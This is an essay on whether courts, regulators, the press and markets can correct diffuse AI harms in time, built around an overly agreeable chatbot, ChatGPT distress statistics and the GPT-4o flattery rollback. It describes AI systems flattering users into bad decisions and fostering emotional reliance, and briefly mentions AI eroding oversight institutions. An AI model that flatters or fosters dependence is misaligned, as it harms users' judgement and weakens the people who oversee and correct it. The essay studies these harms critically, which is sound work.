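# Whether ordinary institutions can correct diffuse harms from AI in time

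## The question and the two main answers

Societies usually correct the harms of a new technology after it has spread. People suffer injuries, someone traces the injuries to a product, and a court, a regulator, a newspaper or a fall in sales forces a change. Scholars and technologists disagree about whether this process can correct harms from artificial intelligence (AI) in time. The doubt is greatest for diffuse harms, which are small or uncertain for each person, spread over many people, often slow to appear and hard to trace to one cause.

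Suppose that a chatbot with several hundred million users gives advice that is slightly too agreeable. It tells a man who has half decided to leave his job that his plan is brave. It tells a woman who would rather skip a follow-up appointment that she knows her own body best. No single answer is scandalous, and nobody is visibly injured. To use invented figures, if 300 million people ask for advice once a week and the agreeable tone tips one decision in ten thousand the wrong way, the result is 30,000 bad decisions a week, or about 1.5 million a year. Nearly all of them would look like ordinary mistakes to the people who made them. Who would notice the pattern, who would act on it, and how soon?

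### The institutions that would have to act

The ordinary institutions that might correct diffuse harms from AI are courts, legislatures, regulators, the press, independent research and markets, all working by their usual procedures. The term does not include an emergency treaty or a government seizure of AI companies.

Andrew Askland of Arizona State University describes the public institutions in his introduction to *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). Judges apply established rules to the disputes that parties bring them. Legislators turn the interests of voters into statutes, and regulators write the detailed rules that put those statutes into effect. Askland wants journalists and places of public learning to follow new technology too. He acknowledges that legislators often care most about re-election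 and that regulators often put their own interests ahead of the purposes of their rules. Markets work differently, through customers leaving for a better product or investors fearing that they will.

All of these need something to prompt them to act. A judge needs a plaintiff who can plead an injury. A regulator usually needs complaints or data, and a reporter needs a story with people in it. Customers have to dislike the flaw, and they may not if the flaw is flattery.

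### Two answers

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, gave the best-known hopeful answer in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. On this normal-technology view, AI is like electricity and the internet, which changed nearly everything but took decades to do it. New AI methods may arrive quickly, but diffusion, the spread of actual use through a society, is slower because people, firms and laws have to change too. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect people and organisations to stay in control and have time to adapt, and they see no need for drastic intervention. They offer this as the median outcome, not a certainty.

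Holders of the outpacing view expect the speed, scale and persuasive reach of AI to exceed what ordinary procedures can handle. The journalist Derek Thompson compares the two camps in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). His example of the outpacing view is Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, who sees a 60 per cent chance that AI will reach recursive self-improvement by 2028, meaning a cycle in which each model builds a better successor. Thompson writes that capabilities growing in this way could strain economies, laws and systems of government. Other versions of the worry don't depend on recursive self-improvement. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes an "accumulative" route to catastrophe, in which many smaller AI-related threats build up and erode political and economic structures. Some writers fear a gradual disempowerment in which AI weakens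 the very institutions that correct harms. These slower versions are more relevant to the agreeable chatbot than a forecast about self-improving machines is.

Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the normal-technology view, call the risks of normal AI extremely serious, though they doubt that these risks threaten human existence. They list worsening inequality, the erosion of social trust, a polluted information ecosystem and the decline of the free press among them, and compare these with the harsh working conditions and exploitation of the Industrial Revolution. Their case is also not an argument against regulating present harms. A review in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, points out that the argument does not extend to laws on misinformation, deepfakes or the displacement of workers.

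Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect correction to happen by itself. Companies in meatpacking, mining and the steamboat trade competed by neglecting safety, and others bore the harm until regulation made the companies pay for it. Correction went worse in social media, where market forces did not bring revenue into line with the public good and regulators were slow. They explain the difference largely by attribution, meaning how easily a harm can be traced to a particular technology, product or firm. Attribution is fairly straightforward after a car crash, but researchers still dispute how social media feeds have affected people. They write that some uses of AI will resemble transport and others will resemble social media. Agreeable chatbots clearly resemble social media, so even the hopeful view gives no reason to expect quick correction.

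Thompson sums up the historical pattern as a period of safety chaos before regulations "eventually catch up". Both camps expect harm, but much of their dispute is over how long regulations will take to catch up and whether the damage done in the meantime will still be reversible. *AI is not normal technology*, an opposing reply on the discussion forum LessWrong, grants that the effects of AI may be gradual at first, but denies that a gradual start shows AI to be continuous with earlier technologies. That reasoning is sound, because both views predict a slow start.

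### Acting before harm and after it

Institutions can act before or after a harm occurs. Beforehand, a regulator can require a licence or a set of tests, or follow the precautionary principle, which in its strict form keeps an innovation off the market until the developer proves it harmless. Afterwards, victims sue, firms recall products and reporters expose what went wrong. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, and his co-author Stevens sort the options into four approaches, which Narayanan and Kapoor adopt. Risk analysis and precaution come before the harm, while liability and resilience come after it. Resilience, the capacity of a society to absorb harm and recover, also belongs partly to the first group because people have to build it in advance. It includes early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of adverse events.

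Acting in advance requires knowing what to look for. Epic, a maker of hospital software, built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool appeared highly accurate in the company's validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor recount that one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in validation the tool could use treatment as evidence of the diagnosis it was meant to predict. Marchant and Stevens conclude, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree, that approaches that rely on acting in advance suit AI poorly because its risks are hard to identify before deployment, when a developer makes a capability available to users.

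Acting after a harm has occurred works best when the harm is obvious. In the Flash Crash of 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes, and high-speed automated trading probably played a part. Everyone could see that something had happened and when, and new curbs on trading followed, including circuit breakers, which halt a market automatically. No such event would mark the day a chatbot became too agreeable. Liability would not easily solve this problem, because Marchant and Stevens count uncertainty about causation among its limits even for harms that are easier to identify.

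### The pacing problem

Even after a harm is discovered, a remedy takes time. Law and regulation tend to change more slowly than the technology they govern, which scholars call the pacing problem. The writer Larry Downes stated it as a law in 2009: "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally". Marchant and his colleagues Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert directed a "Pacing Project" to study this gap at Arizona State's Lincoln Center for Applied Ethics, and the 2011 volume came out of that project.

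In his own chapter of that volume, Marchant finds that the gap was widening because computing power and biological knowledge had grown exponentially, while legislatures, agencies and courts had become slower to react over recent decades. He also gives examples of laws that assume conditions will not change. The US Congress tied clean-air requirements to an ozone standard and made no provision for a change in that standard, even though the same statute requires the Environmental Protection Agency to revise it periodically. After a revision, the requirements would be absurd if enforced as written. Askland observes that privacy rules age in a similar way, because they describe a technology as it was at one moment and the technology has since changed.

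Marchant proposes procedural remedies: faster rule-making, specialised courts, compulsory reviews, and sunset clauses, under which a law lapses unless the legislature renews it. Sunset clauses show how hard the problem is to solve by legislation, because, as Lyn Gaudet and Marchant concede in a later chapter, legislatures often renew expiring rules without looking at them carefully. Peter French, who wrote the foreword, held essentially the outpacing view more than a decade before the present argument over AI. He expected the lag to grow exponentially if left unchecked, until people came to regard law and ethics as an irrelevant antique.

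Others are less worried. The Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), a post on a blog hostile to most technology regulation, accepts that the pacing problem is real. It attributes the problem to rapid innovation, to citizens who quickly adopt new tools and want better ones, and to increasingly dysfunctional government. But it argues that new technology strengthens governments as well as their challengers, and that societies adapt and "muddle through" as they have many times before. The record does contain many successes, though it is a weaker guide to diffuse harms because it can only include recoveries from harms that somebody identified.

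### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a legislature that could pass a law overnight would need to know what to forbid. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, wrote that "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen", and that by the time the need is plain, change has become expensive and slow. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, restates this dilemma as a tension between knowledge and control. A young technology is still taking shape, but its effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and build it into social and economic life, which also makes those effects hard to undo.

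The Collingridge dilemma differs from the pacing problem. Faster procedures would ease the pacing problem but not the dilemma, because speed does not help a regulator who does not yet know that anything is wrong. The Technology Liberation Front post treats the dilemma as little more than the pacing problem restated, and implies that the solution is early control.

In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, Croy (1996) sets out the argument that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know that it has or will have them and are able to change it. Collingridge's example is the car. In 1908 designers could have altered it easily, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with lead in petrol. Today the effects are easy to see, but the car is hard to change because technologies come to depend on one another, and a change in one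 forces changes in many. A technology is entrenched when so much depends on it that changing it is far harder than it once was.

Collingridge thought trying to improve forecasting was hopeless. He advised people to make "corrigible" decisions, meaning ones where they can discover a mistake quickly and cheaply, the damage is small, and they can repair it at little expense. He also recommended keeping several technical options open, managing entrenchment, and making a technology's performance less sensitive to error. He argued that a system of many small units is easier to change than one that depends on a few very large ones. A single chatbot with hundreds of millions of users is nearly the opposite of what he advised. Genus and Stirling complain in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (2018) that later writers often cite his dilemma but read little of his other work.

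Croy makes the serious objection that corrigibility costs money, and early on nobody can say how much of it is worth buying. If nobody in 1908 could foresee smog, nobody could have priced smog monitoring either. He concludes that the advice requires some ability to predict after all, and that people usually have some. The electric car of 1990 was new, but its consequences were much easier to forecast than those of the first cars. The same is true of the chatbot. People have long known what flattery does to judgement, so a developer can foresee the kind of harm, though its size across hundreds of millions of conversations is much harder to predict.

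### What this means for the design of AI

Developers face the dilemma each time they release a model. Suppose a system's values, the standards by which it favours one answer over another, are slightly wrong, and the developer plans to fix them later. Of the two conditions Croy takes from Collingridge, the power to change the system looks easy to meet at first, because a company can retrain or replace a model far more cheaply than a country can rebuild its roads. (This gets harder once other products and people's habits depend on the model's behaviour.) The plan therefore depends mainly on the other condition, that someone will notice the error.

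Narayanan and Kapoor give a reason to expect that someone will catch an AI system's faults before it is trusted with consequential decisions. They imagine a robot whose owner asks it to get paperclips from the store as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or tried to steal, its makers would shut it down and redesign it. More generally, a system has to perform reliably in less critical settings first. That seems a good defence against gross errors, but a system that is slightly too agreeable could pass all those earlier trials, because in a trivial conversation its agreeableness does no harm and may even seem polite.

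How much work a developer should do to get values right before release thus depends partly on how long an error would last afterwards. At the invented rate above, each month an error goes uncorrected adds about 130,000 bad decisions. A developer who can count on researchers, reporters or regulators to find the fault within weeks has a reasonable case for releasing early and fixing the system in use. If finding it would take ten years, or if nobody is looking, that case fails, and the developer has to do more of the work before release and build the system so that outsiders can easily find its errors.

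## What makes a harm diffuse

How long a fault in a chatbot goes unnoticed depends a good deal on the kind of harm it does. A harm is diffuse when it affects many people, has only a small effect on each, appears after a delay, and is hard to trace to its cause. The number of people affected makes the total harm large enough to matter, while the other three features make it hard to notice or prove.

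A harm can have some of these features without the others. A bank that overcharges two million customers by one pound each does a small harm to many people, but the charge appears on the next statement and everyone knows who took the money. A burst dam also harms many people, but severely and within the hour. A surgeon who leaves a clamp inside a patient may cause no trouble for ten years, but the harm is to one person and an X-ray shows the cause. A graduate who cannot find a first job loses a lot straight away, and may never learn whether AI, a weak economy or bad luck was responsible.

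Traceability probably matters most for correction. The bank's customers can easily get their money back because the bank's records list them all. The graduate has no comparable record, though she has lost far more. The harm from the agreeable chatbot has all four features, including delay, because it can take years to recognize a bad career move.

### Accidents, externalities and systemic risk

Shelly Kagan's *Do I Make a Difference?* (2011) describes two polluting factories. One releases poison into a stream, and a girl in the village below drinks the water and dies. The other has a smokestack so tall that the wind scatters its toxin over a vast area, and nobody breathes in more than one molecule of it. But there are thousands of similar factories, and together they release enough toxin to make many people ill. The illness from the smokestacks is a diffuse harm, whereas the poisoning in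 the village is an acute one, with a victim, a date and a culprit.

The smoke is also an externality. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) follows economists and defines an externality as a cost or benefit to a third party outside the transaction. Some externalities are not diffuse harms. An explosion that flattens the house next door is an externality, but its harm is acute. The agreeable chatbot mostly harms its own user, who is a party to the transaction, so most of the damage is not an externality. Unlike the people under the smokestack, that user could in principle switch to another chatbot, but he would have to notice the problem first.

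"Systemic risk" has two meanings. In finance it is the danger that linked failures will bring down a whole system, a collapse that hardly anyone could miss. The European Union's AI Act uses the term for large-scale risks specific to the most capable general-purpose models. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI*, adopt the Act's meaning and sort the risks described in 86 academic documents into 13 categories, without judging how plausible any of them is. They find that these risks tend to build up gradually, and they list unclear responsibility and the difficulty of perceiving harm among the sources of risk. These features resemble those of diffuse harm, but the Act's meaning also covers acute harm, since its examples include major accidents and help with biological weapons. Diffuse harm also doesn't require one failure to trigger others.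 For example, if twice as many people use the agreeable chatbot, the damage may double simply because more people are exposed to it.

### Harm to society

In *Beyond the individual* (2021), Nathalie Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, defines harm as a wrongful setback to an interest and distinguishes harms by whose interest is set back. In her example, a biased facial recognition system does individual harm when it leads to discrimination against one person of colour, and collective harm when such wrongs add up across everyone it treats this way. She also sees a societal harm, because even people the system never scans have an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and that interest is more than the sum of the individual ones.

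In these terms, a diffuse harm is usually a collective harm spread thinly across many people. A societal harm may accompany it, since Smuha expects societal harm to emerge late and from repeated or widespread practices, but the two need different remedies. Smuha gives three reasons why individuals seldom challenge a harmful system: they don't know about the harm or cannot prove its cause (the "knowledge gap problem"), the loss is too small to justify the expense (the "threshold problem"), or they have agreed to the practice in return for some perceived gain (the "egocentrism problem"). Pooling many small claims would ease the threshold problem, but there would still be nobody to claim on behalf of society. To address societal harm, Smuha looks to EU environmental law, which lets members of the public obtain information and challenge public decisions without showing that they were injured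 themselves.

### Parfit's harmless torturers

A harm can be severe even if nobody can feel any one person's contribution to it, and it may then seem odd to blame anyone. The philosopher Derek Parfit addressed this problem in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) with a thought experiment, which Jeff McMahan restates in *Defence Against Parfit's Torturers* (2021). A thousand torturers each have a button and a victim. Pressing the button gives that victim a thousand simultaneous electric shocks for eight hours. Nobody could feel one shock alone, but a thousand together are agony. Someone then rewires the machine so that each button sends one shock to each of the thousand victims. When all the torturers press their buttons, every victim suffers exactly as before, yet no torturer has made a perceptible difference to anybody.

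Parfit thought these "harmless torturers" act just as wrongly as the ordinary ones, and McMahan agrees. The philosopher Shrader-Frechette (1987) recounts that Parfit listed the contrary view, that imperceptible effects cannot make an act wrong, as the fifth of his "mistakes in moral mathematics". Parfit offered two explanations of why the torturers act wrongly. Each may add an imperceptible amount of pain to a thousand people, which comes to a great deal of pain, or each may act wrongly because he belongs to a group that together inflicts agony. In 1984 Parfit recommended the second explanation as less controversial. By the time of *What We Together Do*, a rough draft from 1988, he had withdrawn it and wanted to rely on the effects of single acts. He argued that if lightning had already half charged the machine, pressing the button would be just as wrong as if other torturers had half charged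 it.

McMahan also imagines a thousand "Inflictors," who each give a thousand people a shock they can barely feel. No two Inflictors share a victim, so a million people each suffer a faint annoyance for eight hours. McMahan judges this wrong but much less wrong than torture, even though each Inflictor causes as much total pain as a harmless torturer whose shocks are equally faint. It therefore matters whether small harms accumulate in the same people, which can't be determined by counting users. A chatbot that flatters a different person each day is like the Inflictors. If one man consults it every evening for two years, and each reply leaves him slightly surer of a bad idea, he is closer to the torturers' victims.

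### Must some act make a difference?

Kagan denies that Parfit's case is possible. Suppose a victim is wired to a machine with a thousand switches, and we ask him at each setting whether he is in pain. With no switches on, he says no. If one more switch never changes how he feels, he must also say no with one switch on, with two, and so on up to a thousand, where by assumption he is in excruciating pain. So at least one switch must make a difference he can feel.

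Suppose that *n* people act and that one of their acts, nobody knows which, triggers a total harm *B*. Each act then has a 1/*n* chance of causing *B*, so its expected harm is *B*/*n*, an equal share of the whole. Kagan illustrates this with a butcher who orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever he has sold 25. Most customers have no effect on his orders, but each has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, so the expected effect of buying one chicken is that one more is ordered.

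Critics reply that Kagan's argument about the switches depends on people reporting their own sensations reliably, or on disputed views about vague words such as "pain". Adam Elga (2023), in *Against the no-difference argument*, avoids both problems with a lottery. Suppose a lottery will set a machine at some level from 0 to 999, all equally likely, and someone proposes to raise whatever level comes up by one. If no single step makes the victim worse off, the change is harmless whatever the draw. But both lotteries give the same chance to every level from 1 to 999. The altered one only replaces a 1 in 1,000 chance of no discomfort with an equal chance of horrible discomfort, which is plainly worse. Anyone who thinks an act is permissible when it is guaranteed to leave the victim no worse off must therefore give up the claim that every step is harmless. This seems to rule out the excuse that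 one's own act could not have mattered, though Elga leaves aside the weaker excuse that the chance was too small to count.

If an individual act can make a difference to a collective harm, the contributor is answerable for the risk he took. Otherwise, he can be blamed only as a member of the group that does the harm. Julia Nefsky asks in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm* why someone whose act changes nothing should count as a member. One answer, from the philosopher Christopher Kutz, is that members intend to play their part in a joint project. But Kutz points out that many collective harms involve no joint project. Drivers, for example, collectively damage the climate without intending to act together.

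Much of this puzzle disappears when one company runs a chatbot for several hundred million people, because all the small effects come from that company. Its choice of tone makes a difference on any view. It is still hard to find evidence of the harm, because nobody can easily tell which bad decisions people would have made anyway. The puzzle returns when many firms contribute. Smuha describes a "many hands" problem at three levels, among the suppliers of a system's parts, among the staff of the organisation that uses it, and across the network of organisations that use similar systems.

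A company might also argue that if it made its chatbot less agreeable, users would move to a rival that flattered them just as much. In his 1988 draft, Parfit says that in cases of this kind a party ought to hold back if it loses nothing by doing so and there is some chance that enough others will hold back too. If it would lose something, the parties face a coordination problem, and each needs to know what the others will do. The company expects to lose customers, so its argument supports a rule that also binds all its rivals more than it supports leaving the chatbot as it is.

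### Counting users in distress

OpenAI attempted to measure a possible diffuse harm in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, posted on 27 October 2025. It estimated the share of weekly users whose conversations contained certain signs of distress. ChatGPT then had more than 800 million weekly users, according to the Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress*. Multiplying the shares by 800 million gives the following numbers.

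| Sign in the user's conversations | Share of weekly users | People per week |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

These rows can't be added together, because some users show more than one sign, or multiplied by 52 for a yearly total, because the same person may appear week after week. OpenAI also warns that its estimates may change materially as its methods improve, and that it has to accept some false positives to catch enough real cases. False positives matter a great deal when a condition is rare. If only 0.02 per cent of users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and the detection system caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 0.05 per cent of everyone else, it would flag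 about 560,000 people, the same number as in the table. Roughly 400,000 of them would be false alarms.

Even a perfect count would not show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. People who are already suicidal may turn to a chatbot because it is free, private and available at any hour. The 1.2 million could include people whom the conversation helped, harmed or did not affect. The count for that week could be the same whether ChatGPT harmed 1 per cent of them and helped 2 per cent, or the reverse. To measure its effect, researchers would have to follow similar people who received different replies, or who used no chatbot, and compare what happened to them.

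The figure for emotional attachment is slightly different, because nobody could be attached to ChatGPT if it did not exist. OpenAI is concerned about attachment that comes at the expense of real relationships, well-being or obligations. But a person may have withdrawn from friends before they started using ChatGPT, so the direction of cause is uncertain here too.

OpenAI also estimated that an update had cut the replies that fell short of its standards by 65 to 80 per cent across these areas. This estimate is based on the model's replies and does not yet show how users fared. Clinicians who rated the same replies agreed with one another only 71 to 77 per cent of the time. The weekly count of vulnerable users is still useful as a measure of exposure. If 1.2 million vulnerable people consult one product in a week, a change that harms one in a hundred of them harms 12,000 people.

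### Three hard cases

The Australian Psychological Society page mentions a family who allege that ChatGPT guided a teenager to take his own life. A death of this kind looks like an acute harm because it has a victim, a date and perhaps a full record of the conversations, but it can also be part of a diffuse harm. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a chatbot's habit of agreeing with users raises the yearly risk of suicide by 1 in 100,000 for each of 1.2 million vulnerable people. On average, 12 more people would die each year, but the added risk to each user would be tiny, and nobody could say with confidence which deaths the chatbot had caused.

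The classification should therefore depend on the fault. If a freak reply in a single conversation contributed to a death, the harm is acute, like an injury from one defective brake. If the chatbot behaves the same way in thousands of long conversations, the death is an extreme, visible case of a diffuse harm. OpenAI has tested its models on long, difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, which makes sense only if a model could be generally weak in them. Such deaths may first draw attention to the pattern, but a repair that covers only conversations about suicide would not help the man with the bad career plan.

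More uniform writing is harder to classify. Suppose that millions of people polish their letters and essays with the same few AI systems, and everyone's prose grows more alike. No single letter has to be worse, and many may be better. In a variant of Kagan's factory example, the smoke is harmless to health but darkens the sky. Nobody would miss the light that one particle blocks, but together the particles turn the sky grey for everyone. If readers enjoy variety and each loses a little of it, the harm is diffuse. If no particular reader is worse off but the culture as a whole has fewer ideas to draw on, the change fits Smuha's category of societal harm better. It may not be a harm at all in her sense, which requires that someone has wrongfully set back an interest, because a clearer letter doesn't seem to wrong anyone.

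In the last case, the people harmed also receive benefits that outweigh the harm. Leaded petrol helped engines run smoothly for drivers who also breathed its fumes, and the agreeable chatbot may give a user enough good help to make up for an occasional bad decision. In his 1988 draft, Parfit holds that an act harms someone, in the morally relevant sense, only if it is worse for that person. By that standard, this user has not been harmed, compared with having no chatbot.

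But the fair comparison is probably with the best version of the chatbot that its developer could have released. This follows Kagan's reasoning that blaming the factory owner assumes there was a safer way to dispose of the waste or make the product. If a less flattering version would have helped equally well, flattery has left the user worse off than he needed to be, even if he is better off overall and would recommend the product. If removing the flattery would also remove the help, the developer faces a trade-off, and a net benefit to most users would be a strong reason to keep the product as it is.

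## The steps of correction and what "in time" means

If a chatbot's flattery leaves its users worse off than they needed to be, someone has to notice the harm, trace it to the product and get the developer to change it. The full sequence, called the correction cycle, has five steps: detection, attribution, mobilisation, remedy and compliance. The correction lag is the time from a technology's first widespread use to an effective remedy, so it includes any years when the harm went unnoticed.

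### The five steps

Detection requires people to report what happened to them, and someone to see that the reports form a pattern. Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Move Fast and Mend Things*, used a language model to search 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. It classified about 575,000 of them as describing harms from AI, though 30 per cent of those in a hand-checked sample were false alarms. The resulting categories include some that were missing from expert lists, such as grief when a company withdraws an AI companion. Few posts described large social changes, and those about the centralisation of power were too rare to form a category. The method might also miss the harms of overly agreeable chatbots. The model extracted "Sycophancy and excessive agreement" as a concept, but none of the 47 final subcategories has that name. This kind of detection can't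 happen before people notice a harm themselves, and someone who enjoys flattery has little reason to complain about it.

Attribution requires comparing people who used the suspected product with similar people who did not. AI products may change before researchers can finish the comparison. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, traces the history of GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024 and kept as ChatGPT's default model for 451 days. A two-year study would have outlasted that period. In September 2025 the head of ChatGPT confirmed that the system could switch models in the middle of an emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. Researchers therefore could not assume that GPT-4o had written the replies that mattered most.

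*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a general condition in which important changes to a system come faster than people can assess and respond to them. It adds that safeguards may still work under this condition, because existing restrictions may cover a change and a developer can postpone a release. A finding that an old model flatters people also remains useful if its successors do so for the same reason.

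Mobilisation turns a finding into pressure on someone with the power to act. It fails if each loss is too small to fight over, or if the evidence goes to the wrong people. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of how institutions revise their use of AI, gives the example of an advisory panel whose findings never reach the people who control the contracts. Users may also mobilise against a change. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o in August 2025, enough users objected that the company brought it back.

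A remedy changes the product or the way people use it, and may compensate those already harmed. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists five ways to correct a model after release: restrict certain users, limit how often people can use it, disable capabilities, forbid particular uses, or shut it down. A remedy can fail because it is too narrow or does too much damage of its own. Shutting a model down, for example, disrupts other people's products and research that depend on it.

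Compliance means that conduct changes. *What Comes After Harm?* (Xiao, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a New York City law that requires employers to disclose their use of AI in hiring and publish audit results, but not to act on the findings. Critics say that a firm can satisfy the law with superficial disclosures or by inserting a human reviewer into the process.

Xiao and colleagues also studied what followed 1,060 reported AI incidents. Someone acknowledged the harm in 54 per cent of them and assigned responsibility in 47 per cent, but only 15 per cent led to any remedy for those affected. Compensation appeared in 6 per cent, and a company discontinued the product or feature in 4 per cent. Reforms were more common, at 28 per cent, so some incidents led to reform without a remedy. These figures come from a language model's reading of mostly public sources such as news reports, which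 would miss any fixes that companies made quietly. They also cover only harms that somebody had already detected, so the share of all diffuse harms that reaches a remedy is probably lower.

### Liu's three lags

In *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, Liu (2026) divides the delay differently, focusing on robots and other machines that combine AI with sensing and movement. Observational lag lasts until the authorities can reliably see where these machines are in use and what they are doing to people's work. Institutional lag is the time between a verified signal and a substantive response. Distributive lag is the time between measurable effects on wages, hours or regional employment and the arrival of help for the workers or regions affected.

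Suppose that robots take over the carrying in a warehouse while people keep picking and packing. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics don't change, although hours or pay may be falling. This is an example of observational lag, which roughly covers detection and the part of attribution that consists of verifying the signal. Institutional lag corresponds to mobilisation and the start of a remedy. Distributive lag has no exact counterpart in the correction cycle, because a regulator can fix a product without helping people already hurt by it. Liu notes that the lags need not occur in order, and that workers can go without help even when everyone can see what is happening to them.

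Liu counts a lag as over only when a response changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, starts a funded adjustment scheme or delivers material support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count. In the incidents that Xiao and colleagues studied, the most common response was a communication from whoever had caused the harm. These communications appeared in 51 per cent of cases, and none of them would have ended a lag under Liu's rule.

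Even so, Liu's institutional lag ends earlier than the correction lag. If a regulator opens a formal inquiry into a chatbot in year 5 and the developer fixes the fault in year 9, the institutional lag ends in year 5 and the correction lag in year 9. A formal inquiry is progress, but it may close without changing anything, and people continue to use the product in the meantime. Liu also warns that speed alone can mislead, because regulators may respond promptly to every deployment they can see but see only a small share of all deployments.

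### Three deadlines

Whether nine years is soon enough depends on what harm the delay allows. One possible deadline is when the total harm exceeds a tolerable amount. At the invented rate of 30,000 bad decisions a week, a society willing to accept half a million would have less than four months to correct the agreeable chatbot. People would disagree about the right limit, and for most diffuse harms nobody has proposed one.

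Another deadline is when the technology becomes entrenched. As *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains, groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct efforts to control it. The case of GPT-4o suggests that such a group can form around a chatbot within 15 months. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) examined 1,482 posts opposing the model's removal and found that 402 expressed a personal attachment to it. Other users had built their work around it, including one who called it a partner in a creative business. The posts came from the users who minded most, so they don't measure how common such attachment was. Despite this dependence, OpenAI was able to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice, according to Wu.

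The last deadline is the point at which the harm damages society's capacity to correct it. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that human authority over the most advanced AI is real only as long as particular people and organisations can exercise it, which requires information, independence, time and practical power. A harm that reduces any of these also lengthens the correction lag. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) gives a small-scale example. Conversations with an AI system made people less likely to believe false news, but the participants did not learn to spot it themselves and relied increasingly on the system's judgement. They would therefore have difficulty noticing if the system later went wrong.

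A correction can meet one of these deadlines and miss another. After five years and 7.8 million bad decisions, the chatbot's developer might still be able to change its tone overnight. Most people would consider that too late to keep the harm tolerable, but it would be early enough to avoid entrenchment. A hospital that dismisses its radiologists because an AI tool reads scans well would find it slow and expensive to go back, even if the tool has not yet harmed a patient. And if a few hundred safety inspectors lose the ability to find faults without AI, the direct harm may be tiny, but they can no longer catch the next error as they would have before.

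### How much exposure builds up before the remedy

Cumulative harm is the easiest of the three to put into numbers. Let *p*(*t*) be the share of the population using a technology *t* years after widespread use begins, and let *T* be the correction lag. Cumulative exposure is the integral of that share from first use to remedy:

*E* = ∫₀ᵀ *p*(*t*) d*t*

The unit is the population-year, which equals one year of use by the whole population or ten years of use by a tenth of it. If each person's year of use does the same expected harm, total harm is proportional to *E*.

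New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few non-users remain. The standard formula for this is the logistic curve. If 1 per cent of the population uses the technology at the start, the curve is *p*(*t*) = 1/(1 + 99*e*⁻ᵇᵗ), where *b* is 4.39 divided by the number of years use takes to rise from 10 to 90 per cent. The integral is then *E* = (1/*b*) ln[(*e*ᵇᵀ + 99)/100].

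The inputs below are assumptions and do not describe any real technology. Use starts at 1 per cent, everyone eventually adopts the technology, and a remedy that stops the harm completely arrives after 12 years. Only the speed of adoption differs between cases.

| | Slow spread | Fast spread |
|---|---|---|
| Rise from 10% to 90% of the population (assumed) | 20 years | 4 years |
| Correction lag (assumed) | 12 years | 12 years |
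| Share using the technology at the remedy | 12% | over 99% |
| Cumulative exposure | 0.56 population-years | 7.8 population-years |

Spreading five times as fast produces about 14 times the exposure. By the time the remedy arrives, the slow technology has been above 10 per cent adoption for only a year, while the fast one has been above 90 per cent for nearly six. In a country of 50 million people, that amounts to 28 million person-years of use for the slow technology and 390 million for the fast one. The factor of 14 depends on the assumed lag, and would be less than 3 with a lag of 30 years, because the slow technology would also have reached most people by then.

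Institutions would have to deliver the remedy in about 4 years instead of 12 to limit the total harm from the fast technology to 0.56 population-years. But 46 per cent of the population would already be using the technology by then, compared with 12 per cent in the slow case. So institutions could speed up enough to keep the total harm the same and still act after the technology had become entrenched.

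### Where the calculation is too simple

The lag would probably be shorter than 12 years if a technology spread faster, because more users produce more cases, which can make a pattern visible sooner. Suppose researchers detect the harm once exposure reaches 0.2 population-years, which takes 7.8 years with slow spread and 3 years with fast spread. If the remaining steps take 4.2 years either way, the fast technology's lag falls to 7.2 years and its exposure to about 3 population-years. That is still more than five times the slow total, but well below 14 times. This adjustment favours the normal-technology view, though it is much smaller for a harm that takes a decade to appear in each person.

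A chatbot also differs from a car because its developer can change it for every user within days. This shortens the remedy step but none of the earlier ones. If detection, attribution and mobilisation take 10 of the 12 years, cutting the last 2 years to a few days reduces the fast technology's exposure by only about a quarter, from 7.8 to 5.8 population-years.

The history of GPT-4o fits this fairly well. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled back an update that had made the model overly flattering. The change had been abrupt, and users could compare it with the model's earlier behavior. Emotional reliance on GPT-4o was a slower problem. Wu notes that OpenAI claimed to have reduced unhealthy reliance in GPT-5, which came out 15 months after GPT-4o. Central control can also work against users, since an update that makes a chatbot worse can reach everyone as quickly as a repair.

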